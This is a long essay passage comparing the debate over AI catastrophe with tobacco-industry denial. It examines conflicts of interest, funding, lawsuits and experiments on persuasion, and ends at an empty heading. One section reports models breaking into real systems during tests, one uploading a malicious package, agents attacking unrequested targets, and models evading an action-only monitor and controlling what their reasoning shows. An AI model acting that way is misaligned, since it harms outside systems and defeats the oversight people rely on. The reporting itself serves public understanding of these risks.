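Casper and colleagues argue that, for an unprecedented harm, waiting for proof guarantees delay. Many engineering disasters follow a long run of success. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times, and engineers discounted safety warnings before the tenth launch, which killed the crew, partly because of that record. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company. "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay," he wrote, adding that it was usually the first reaction of the guilty.

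Green's remark is damning about tobacco because researchers had already counted the deaths, but less so about people who want evidence of a harm that has not happened. Anyone could also use the argument from delay to demand action against any disaster they can imagine, so a government still needs some reason to single out AI. Casper and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking first for measures that would produce evidence and cost little if the danger turned out to be small. Narayanan was one of the 17 researchers whose 2024 article supported some of the same measures, so the two sides disagree mainly about more expensive rules.

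Honest people can differ on how much evidence those rules require. There would be better reason to suspect a skeptic who kept changing the standard, asking for one kind of evidence, getting it and then asking for another.

### What AI models did in 2026

Some of the evidence that skeptics asked for in 2024 now exists. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning that the models did not act as their developers intended. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued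 their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate case reported by British government testers.

A skeptic can fairly reply that people had given the models hacking tasks, and that a human mistake made the targets real. But a system that keeps going despite signs that it is attacking real computers is also what safety researchers have long warned about.

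The second finding concerns oversight. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that this method is getting weaker. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments), the models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

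| What testers observed | What a catastrophe would also require |
|---|---|
| Models broke into real systems while carrying out assigned tasks | A model that does so for a goal nobody gave it, on a scale that people cannot contain |
| Models told to escape got past a monitor in a weak sandbox | A model that tries to escape unprompted and defeats strong security |
| Models can control what their reasoning shows when asked | A model that hides its reasoning to deceive its developers |
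| Models solve hard problems without visible reasoning | Dangerous plans that developers cannot detect by any other method |

These tests resemble Ernst Wynder's experiments on mice more than Doll and Hill's studies of patients. A researcher produces a small version of the harm in an artificial setting, and people then argue about whether the result applies to the real world. The tobacco industry was wrong to dismiss the mouse experiments, largely because studies of patients pointed to the same conclusion, but AI has no equivalent of those patient studies.

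Even so, a well-informed skeptic can no longer claim that AI systems do only what people intend. Published results contradict that claim, including results from a company that sells the systems. A skeptic can still reasonably say that these findings are a long way from human extinction.

### Experts who build what they study

The doctors who linked smoking to cancer did not work for cigarette companies. AI has no comparable group of outside experts, so Baum likened AI researchers to tobacco growers studying cancer. These researchers and their employers stand to lose if governments restrict AI, and Baum feared that companies would therefore have a large and lasting supply of persuasive skeptics, many of whom they would not need to pay.

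If he was right about the incentive, surveys of AI researchers should understate the danger. But builders may also exaggerate it, because it can be flattering to think that your work could end the world. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research from the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed.

There is a little evidence on how researchers' opinions about AI risk vary with their employers. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but about as likely to say that most people do not understand those risks. AI Impacts compared groups in its 2023 survey and found a median of at least 5 percent for extinction or similar outcomes in both industry and academia. This gives no sign that people in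 industry dismiss the risk, but it is a crude test of how company ties affect opinions, because the medians could still differ above that level and people choose their employers.

Some of them have warned about it in public. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The statement does not mention extinction, and the signers may not be typical of their companies. Still, no comparable number of tobacco growers ever signed a warning about cigarettes. Baum was right that the experts would be the people building AI, but many of them have turned out to be alarmed.

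Another consequence of his point concerns access. Wynder could buy cigarettes and make his own tar, but an outside researcher cannot test a model that a company has not released, and often has no way to learn why a released one misbehaved. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Whether outside scientists can establish that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't, will depend heavily on what the companies choose to reveal.

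### What the companies know and withhold

An AI company cannot know that a catastrophe is coming in the way that R.J. Reynolds could know what was in its cigarette smoke. But it can learn, well before the public does, how its unreleased models behave in tests, how fast they are improving and how worried its own staff are.

The most direct testimony about staff comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder language with the press, but that he has heard them express fear. This is stronger evidence than Max Tegmark's remark about executives "freaking out," because Coxon worked alongside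 the people he describes. However, he didn't name any of them in that post, and softening a warning is different from denying the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

A company's knowledge of how fast its own models are improving is easier to document. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters for catastrophic risk because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix dangerous behavior.

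Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a method for accelerating AI research would be valuable to any competitor, but a company with something to hide could say the same. The case differs from Exxon's and R.J. Reynolds's mainly because an outside evaluator saw the evidence and published its own conclusion, which was not especially comfortable for Anthropic.

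In a separate review, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's internal data thus differed from what it had published, and in the direction an accuser would expect, but METR could identify the gap because Anthropic had shared the data. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed such an effect from current ones. Exxon's chief executives, by contrast, were still disparaging climate models decades after the company's scientists had made accurate forecasts with them. Nothing published so far shows that Anthropic understated its progress on purpose.

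### Lawsuits and the search for an Exxon memo

Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal documents public, and they may do the same for some of the AI companies' files. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The 83-page complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. Florida's attorney general wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. More than 20 lawsuits were pending against the company at the time.

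If these cases go forward, each side will have to hand over relevant documents in discovery, and the plaintiffs will look for evidence of what OpenAI knew about harm to its users and when. They might also find a safety team's warnings about other dangers, or messages in which executives discuss how much testing to skip. But judges limit discovery to what bears on the case, and a plaintiff suing over a suicide has no obvious claim to emails about human extinction. Companies can also settle before much comes out, as the chatbot company Character.AI did. The tobacco papers became a public archive partly because Judge Kessler ordered the companies to keep their litigation documents open.

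AI companies may also have written less down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in email, because an opposing lawyer could later show the messages to a jury. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 case in which Ford lost after its employees had discussed risks in writing. They conclude that companies will tend to suppress such records unless the law requires them, and partly for this reason they want rules that force developers to document risks. So if the lawsuits turn up nothing, that will be only weak evidence that the companies had nothing to hide.

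A discovery like the one about Exxon would need three pieces of evidence. The first is a dated document by named employees, such as a memo in which a safety team estimated a 20 percent chance that the next generation of models would escape human control. The second is proof that executives had read it. The third is a statement from about the same time in which those executives told the public, or a legislature, that such fears had no basis. With enough documents, researchers could repeat Supran and colleagues' analysis of Exxon by comparing every internal forecast and test result with what outside scientists believed at the time and with the company's public statements.

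Much of what people might find would fall short of this. An engineer's frightened message to a friend would show only what one engineer thought. A high internal estimate of the risk would be unremarkable if the chief executive had given a similar number in an interview. Hidden test results would be more serious, especially if the company had published only the reassuring ones, because that would be selective sharing regardless of what anyone believed about extinction.

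Most of the reports of private fear come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders warn about catastrophe in public. The best-known skeptics with industry ties are Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta, and Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. A memo proving that Anthropic's staff are terrified would be no evidence that either man disbelieves what he says. Someone would need documents from Meta or Andreessen Horowitz to show that.

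## The same accusation turned on those who warn

In 1954 cigarette makers told smokers they believed their products were not injurious to health. The heads of several frontier AI companies, by contrast, have said publicly that their product could kill everyone.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That November he made the tobacco comparison himself, saying on CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies,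 which knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

It is hard to accuse a company of denying a danger when its chief executive warns about it. Some critics have made the opposite accusation, that the warnings are good for business. Others say that wealthy donors pay for the alarm. Like the charge against skeptics, both accusations explain what someone says about AI by who profits from it.

### Coxon's resignation and the pacing proposals

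Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, brought these suspicions to a much larger audience. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

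People more senior than Coxon had said similar things before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. One reason may be that much of the public had turned against data centers in the meantime. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade," in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

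Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing," as Axios put it. Anthropic was then weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Also, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

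Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would include audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

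Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on November 30 with an OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't. In the same post, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

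### Fear as advertising

One theory is that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it, because customers may infer that a system smart enough to kill everyone can also do work such as accounting. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing." The company made the accusation more plausible in June 2026 when, days after confidentially filing to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

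Matt Stoller, a writer on monopolies, made the accusation two days after Coxon resigned. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026), he wrote that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic." He noted that a public offering would turn many people who warn of doom into millionaires and billionaires, although the companies were probably unprofitable and faced cheaper Chinese competitors.

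The warnings evidently did not scare investors away. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. But investors had other reasons to want shares in one of the fastest-growing start-ups in history, and nobody knows what they would have paid if its staff had not given the warnings.

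Coxon's and Hubinger's statements also make poor advertising. A company might like customers to hear that its product is immensely powerful and that no other company can be trusted with it, but Coxon said that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, and Hubinger said that it had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The theory doesn't fit OpenAI well either, since Altman said that same week that it would be "ill-advised" for his company to go public then.

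Amodei's warnings are more useful to his company, because he presents Anthropic as the careful builder. A columnist quoted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* suggests that such talk may also help AI companies hire engineers from a culture steeped in these fears. Amodei's November essay more or less confirms that a reputation for caution helps with hiring. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He offered this as proof that safety can be good for business, and he may be right. It also means he has a commercial reason to talk about safety, whether or not he is sincere.

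### Distraction from present harms

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, made this argument in April 2026. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, false information and deepfakes. That March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives among them observed it. The statement on extinction followed in May. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating its words, and she then praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. AlgorithmWatch says that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

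The group does not claim there was a conspiracy. It thinks executives are more likely to have seen how well the story worked and kept using it than to have held a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel.

The sequence of events is suggestive, but von der Leyen may have had other reasons for wanting weaker rules. The AI Act that passed in 2024 still regulated AI used in hiring, credit and policing, so talk of extinction had not displaced those subjects. The complaint about the moratorium applies to Musk, who founded his own AI company in 2023, but not to Altman or Amodei, who never signed the letter calling for it. Amodei still says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

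Attention can also shift without the companies' help. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), the journalist Karl Bode calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from a problem he considers deadlier, which is that American regulators no longer function. Editors could cause this misdirection by chasing readers.

In the paper *Industrial Distraction*, the philosophers of science David Freeborn and Cailin O'Connor use models of how people reason about causes to explain why companies can mislead the public by deliberately distracting it with accurate research. Coca-Cola, for example, funded scientists who stressed lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

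For example, suppose a listener knows that sugary drinks, inactivity or both are making people heavier, and considers the three possibilities equally likely. Drinks are a cause in two of the three, so she puts their chance of being a cause at 67 percent. Then she reads a sound study proving that inactivity is a cause. That rules out "drinks alone" and leaves "inactivity alone" and "both," so her figure for drinks falls to 50 percent. She has reasoned correctly from a true finding, yet she now thinks drinks are less likely to be a cause even though she has learned nothing about them.

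This mechanism does not apply to AI. Inactivity and soda are rival explanations for the same weight gain, but extinction and discrimination are separate harms. Evidence that AI might escape human control is no reason to think that a hiring program treats women fairly. If anything, it should make people more suspicious of the companies. Freeborn and O'Connor also study how accurate research can mislead people, whereas most critics who call the talk of extinction a distraction think it is exaggerated or baseless.

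The theory therefore has to rest on the claim that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in 2025, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI's existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence that the warnings don't distract the public, but it does not settle whether they distract legislatures, which have limited time to spend on bills.

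This theory, like Max Tegmark's opposite complaint about lobbying, still lacks a document or witness showing that a company meant to distract anyone.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Amodei of pursuing "regulatory capture," as Fortune (2026) reported. On this theory, Anthropic frightens governments into adopting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a ten-person start-up can't pay people to handle complicated compliance rules, as Anthropic can. It adds that if the rules also restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, businesses will have to rent AI from a company like Anthropic.

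A rule can have this effect even if the people who proposed it meant well. The strength of the effect depends on who has to comply. Both the RAISE Act and SB 1047 targeted the biggest developers, so a ten-person start-up would rarely have had to worry about either. Larger companies that give their models away, as Meta did, have a better case.

Critics on the left make a different complaint about capture. In October 2026 *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "a bad joke."

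Sacks fears that Anthropic wants rules strict enough to crush its competitors, while Merchant fears that the rules it wants are too weak to restrain Anthropic. One law could do both if it were expensive to follow but didn't restrain anyone. But the two critics need different evidence to support their claims, and they would want to amend the bill in opposite directions.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, and said that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company trying to capture its regulator would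 normally want the opposite on both points, because it would benefit greatly from a single weak national law and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's final bill and lobbying will show how firmly the company holds these positions.

The pacing proposals are harder to judge. A limit on how fast everyone may advance tends to keep the leading company ahead, whereas a fixed ceiling on AI capability holds back the leader first and lets the others catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage." This would attract a company that wanted to protect its position, but also one that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared losing its customers to a less careful rival.

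Stoller's main worry is that the companies are asking to write their own rules, which would be a problem even if every executive's fear of AI were sincere.

### What Alexander and Lovely reply

Alexander says that all three theories are "clearly false." His better argument is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI years before Anthropic existed. In October 2013 he took part in a discussion of superintelligence and its dangers with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about them. The record runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in technology then, and OpenAI had not been founded. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. An adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body.

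That is close to the plan Amodei published nine years later, so he can't have invented it to sell shares. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These dates are strong evidence that both men believed what they were saying at the time, but weaker evidence about why they choose to say it now, because what they emphasize has changed with their circumstances. Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete, traces the changes up to late 2024. By November 2023 Altman was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. The next month Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer."

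Lovely suspected that investors, lawyers and fear of regulation had made the executives more cautious about what they said, though he allowed that they might have changed their minds. Either way, if the warnings were advertising, they should have grown louder in those years, because both companies were raising a lot of money. The advertising theory fits 2026 better, when the warnings grew as Anthropic prepared to go public. But AI agents also broke into real computer systems that year, which would have alarmed people who were sincere about the danger.

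Alexander also argues that experts with no company affiliation worry just as much, citing the survey of AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their concern is strong evidence against the idea that the companies made up the danger. It is weaker evidence about why a particular executive talks about it, since a company can exploit a fear it did not create.

Alexander's examples are also less independent than he suggests. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely. Alexander lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano among those who left a company and went on to warn about AI. Christiano did leave OpenAI in 2021, but he joined its board in September 2026, according to Axios, a month before Alexander's essay came out. Christiano was warning about AI long before he joined the board. Still, Alexander leaves out this tie, and a critic would emphasize a similar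 omission by a skeptic's defender.

Lovely argues that most of the industry plays the risk down. If fear of extinction were good for technology companies, their leaders should be eager to spread it. He reviewed public statements by the current heads of the biggest ones and found that only Musk had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said AI worked no differently from a microwave oven.

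This refutes the idea that "Big Tech" as a whole is behind the alarm. It is less effective against critics of Anthropic and OpenAI in particular. Huang's calm is little evidence about Amodei's motives, because their companies may have different interests. Nvidia sells more chips if everyone builds AI as fast as possible, while a company that rents out a closed model might gain from rules that restrict open ones.

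One of Lovely's stories bears on the original charge against skeptics. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including Yann LeCun. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This is better evidence of a political motive than anything Seth Baum had in 2018, when he mentioned Zuckerberg as a possible case. But it does not show that Zuckerberg or LeCun secretly thought Musk was right, because an executive who considered the warnings nonsense would have been at least as annoyed by them.

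### The claim that donors buy the alarm

Many of the people who warn about AI have never worked for an AI company, and for these people critics point instead to their funding. Sacks describes a "doomer industrial complex" of research groups, campaigners and journalists that depends on money from a few billionaires. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has tallied more than $1 billion in such funding.

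Much of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, through Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, is another large donor. In 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave Tegmark's Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper. A total like Weiss-Blatt's does not show how much paid for persuasion and how much for technical research, such as ways to detect when a model is lying. A company that wanted to sell reliable AI might fund that research itself.

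The Future of Life Institute has funded online creators to make content about AI's dangers, and other groups offer creators paid fellowships. These arrangements look much like Build American AI's offers to influencers.

Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep learning laboratory and now runs an AI investment fund, has compared alarm about AI to oil companies stoking fear of nuclear power. The comparison has some historical basis. Robert Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, gave early money to Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against nuclear plants. The campaigners were presumably sincere, and oil companies stood to gain if the campaign succeeded.

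The comparison works only if the people who fund warnings about AI profit when the public fears it. Two of these funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. Their shares would probably lose value if governments slowed AI development sharply, and they would then be more like oilmen who invested in nuclear power and paid people to protest against it. They could still gain from rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Ng accused large technology companies of seeking this kind of advantage in 2023, when he said they were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. His analogy therefore depends on the claim that regulation would benefit the funders in this way. Ng also has a financial interest in the debate, since his fund invests in companies that build with AI.

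The funders answer that they paid for work on AI risk because hardly anyone else would. Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 that the subject was important and neglected, years before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. It also publishes its grants and has sometimes been frank about its conflicts of interest. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The Future of Life Institute says it takes no money from large technology companies, although Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, before he had an AI company of his own.

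These answers reasonably address the accusation of secrecy, but they do not rule out a funding effect. A donor who pays worried researchers to publish more will fill the literature with worried papers, even if everyone involved is honest. The same kind of selection filled heart research with favorable papers. Young researchers who depend on such grants might also hesitate to say that the danger is small. As with company money, nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is.

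### Four questions for both sides

A fair critic would ask the same questions about skeptics and people who warn of AI catastrophe: who pays them, whether they disclose it, whether they held their view before they had the money, and whether they have lost anything by holding it.

| Speaker | Who pays or has paid | Is it public? | Did the view come before the money? | Has it cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
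| Amodei (warns) | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by 2013 | Some, by his own account |
| Altman (warns) | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, by early 2015 | OpenAI says a pause in training did |
| Coxon (warns) | OpenAI and Anthropic, until he quit | Yes | Not known | His job and future shares |
| Hinton (warns) | Google, until 2023 | Yes | No, he changed his mind late | His position at Google |
| LeCun (skeptic) | Meta, then AMI Labs | Yes | Before AMI Labs; not shown for Meta | Little, though he criticized technology Meta was buying |
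| Casado (skeptic) | Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | Not known | Nothing obvious |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (skeptics) | Princeton; Facebook, where Kapoor was an engineer before his doctorate | Yes | Not known | Nothing obvious |

Nearly everyone who knows a lot about AI has taken money from someone with an interest in it, so the first question rules out hardly anyone. Disclosure is a more useful test because it concerns conduct. The worst failure on record is the industry's use of influencer deals that hid Build American AI's role, but the rule has to apply to safety groups too. Viewers of a video about extinction should be told that a safety organization paid its maker, for the same reason they should be told who is paying for a video about China.

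The test of which came first, the view or the money, favors Amodei and partly favors LeCun, but it is unfair to people who change their minds. Hinton's warnings fail it because he worked at Google for years before he became alarmed, even though his views moved away from what suited his employer. A skeptic who used to worry about AI but found new evidence reassuring deserves the same allowance, even if he had taken a company job in the meantime. In that case, a critic would have more reason to check the evidence.

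Financial sacrifice is the hardest sign of sincerity to fake, but also the easiest to exaggerate. Alexander says that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in shares. Bode points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Start-up employees usually earn their shares over several years and often get none in the first, so Coxon may mostly have given up shares he had not yet earned. Giving those up ten weeks before a public offering is still a real sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo's potential loss was more definite. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he stood to lose about $2 million in shares he already had.

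The companies' own sacrifices are harder to assess. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost." Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who is at least as worried about AI as Amodei, thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes not. The embedded evaluators are a more convincing example, because outsiders can see whether they publish anything that embarrasses the company.

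Some of Amodei's critics think he has asked for too little, given what he says he believes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected to his earlier preference for transparency laws first and binding rules later, because he also thought the danger might be less than a year away. A cynic could take this mismatch as proof that he doesn't mean his warnings, but he might have been asking for what he thought Congress would pass. By November he was asking for considerably more.

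Skeptics have had fewer chances to show that they would make sacrifices for their view. Narayanan and Kapoor gain little from a company's success, but they have also given up little by doubting that AI will cause extinction. People can be sincere without sacrificing anything for their views, and those who do make sacrifices can still be wrong, as were people who gave up careers to prepare for earlier doomsdays.

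## What the charge does to the people who hear it

Most people who hear that a skeptic of AI risk is beholden to the industry will never look up when he formed his views or what he disclosed, and will probably believe him less. No one appears to have run an experiment on the charge itself, but psychologists have tested its two main parts, the allegation that a scientist has a financial interest and the story of how tobacco companies fooled the public.

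### Attacks on motives and attacks on evidence

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 college students a list of scientific claims, each from a named scientist. In one, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some students saw only the claim. Others also read that his study had no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years, or one of four other criticisms. The researchers asked students to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the scientist, and to rate it on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose." They repeated the experiment with 199 American adults.

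The table gives the average loss of support in points on that scale. The effect size, in parentheses, is the same loss divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied.

| What readers learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist had a financial interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| He had made up data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
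| He had made up data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| His degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| His peers thought him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Criticizing the evidence did not do measurably more damage than attacking motives alone, though Barnes and colleagues had expected it to. Four of the six criticisms, including allegations of a consulting contract, a missing control group, and outright fraud, had effects too similar to tell apart statistically. The other two had no clear effect.

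That reaction may be rational. Barnes and colleagues had invented the subjects of the claims or chosen obscure ones, so readers had little to go on except the scientist's word, and a financial tie is a fair reason to discount it. But the experiment cannot show whether readers discounted it by the right amount, and the scientist had no chance to reply. Allegations about AI skeptics may have a smaller effect, since many people already have opinions about AI.

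An allegation of bias can lower belief in a sound finding as easily as in a bad one. Barnes and colleagues cite a count in which 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites claimed that conflicts of interest are widespread in medicine. They suspect this tactic partly explains the anti-vaccine movement's success.

Their results also suggest that attacking the person as well as the work may add little. Accusing Martinez of making up the data discredits both him and his study, yet it did no more harm than pointing out a flaw in the study. Barnes and colleagues suggest that readers had little trust left to lose. A critic who already has a good answer to a skeptic's argument may therefore gain little by also bringing up the skeptic's shares.

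### The tobacco story as a warning

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested whether people who know how the tobacco industry misled the public are harder to mislead about the climate. "Inoculation" means warning people about a misleading argument and explaining what is wrong with it before they encounter it.

In the first of two experiments, 714 Americans estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The true figure is about 97 percent. People who had read nothing guessed 68.9 percent on average. Those who had read a mock news article giving equal space to climate scientists and contrarians guessed 63.5 percent. A third group learned how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make scientists look divided, then read the same article and guessed 70.0 percent.

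Telling people the 97 percent figure before they read the article worked much better, raising the average guess to 86.1 percent. The tobacco story did not improve on that, and its overall effect on the guesses was not statistically significant when Cook and colleagues analyzed all the groups that read the article. But it made people trust contrarian scientists less, without reducing their trust in climate scientists.

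The second experiment, with 392 people, was about fake experts. Some participants saw an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians called Lucky Strikes "less irritating," along with an explanation of how advertisers use people who only seem to be experts. Some then read about a real petition in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees rejected human-caused warming. Over 99 percent of the signers had no expertise in climate science.

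Neither the petition nor the warning significantly changed the average estimate of scientific agreement. But the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept climate change, and the warning prevented this. The warning didn't mention the petition or the people behind it, so readers must have applied the lesson themselves. Again, the warning did not lower trust in climate scientists.

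These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to teach the history of tobacco, but Cook and colleagues knew which side was misleading people. There is no consensus on AI catastrophe, so the same lesson would probably make listeners trust AI skeptics less whether or not the skeptics were right. The lesson about fake experts also fits the AI debate badly, because Yann LeCun is a real expert.

### Better judgment or more distrust

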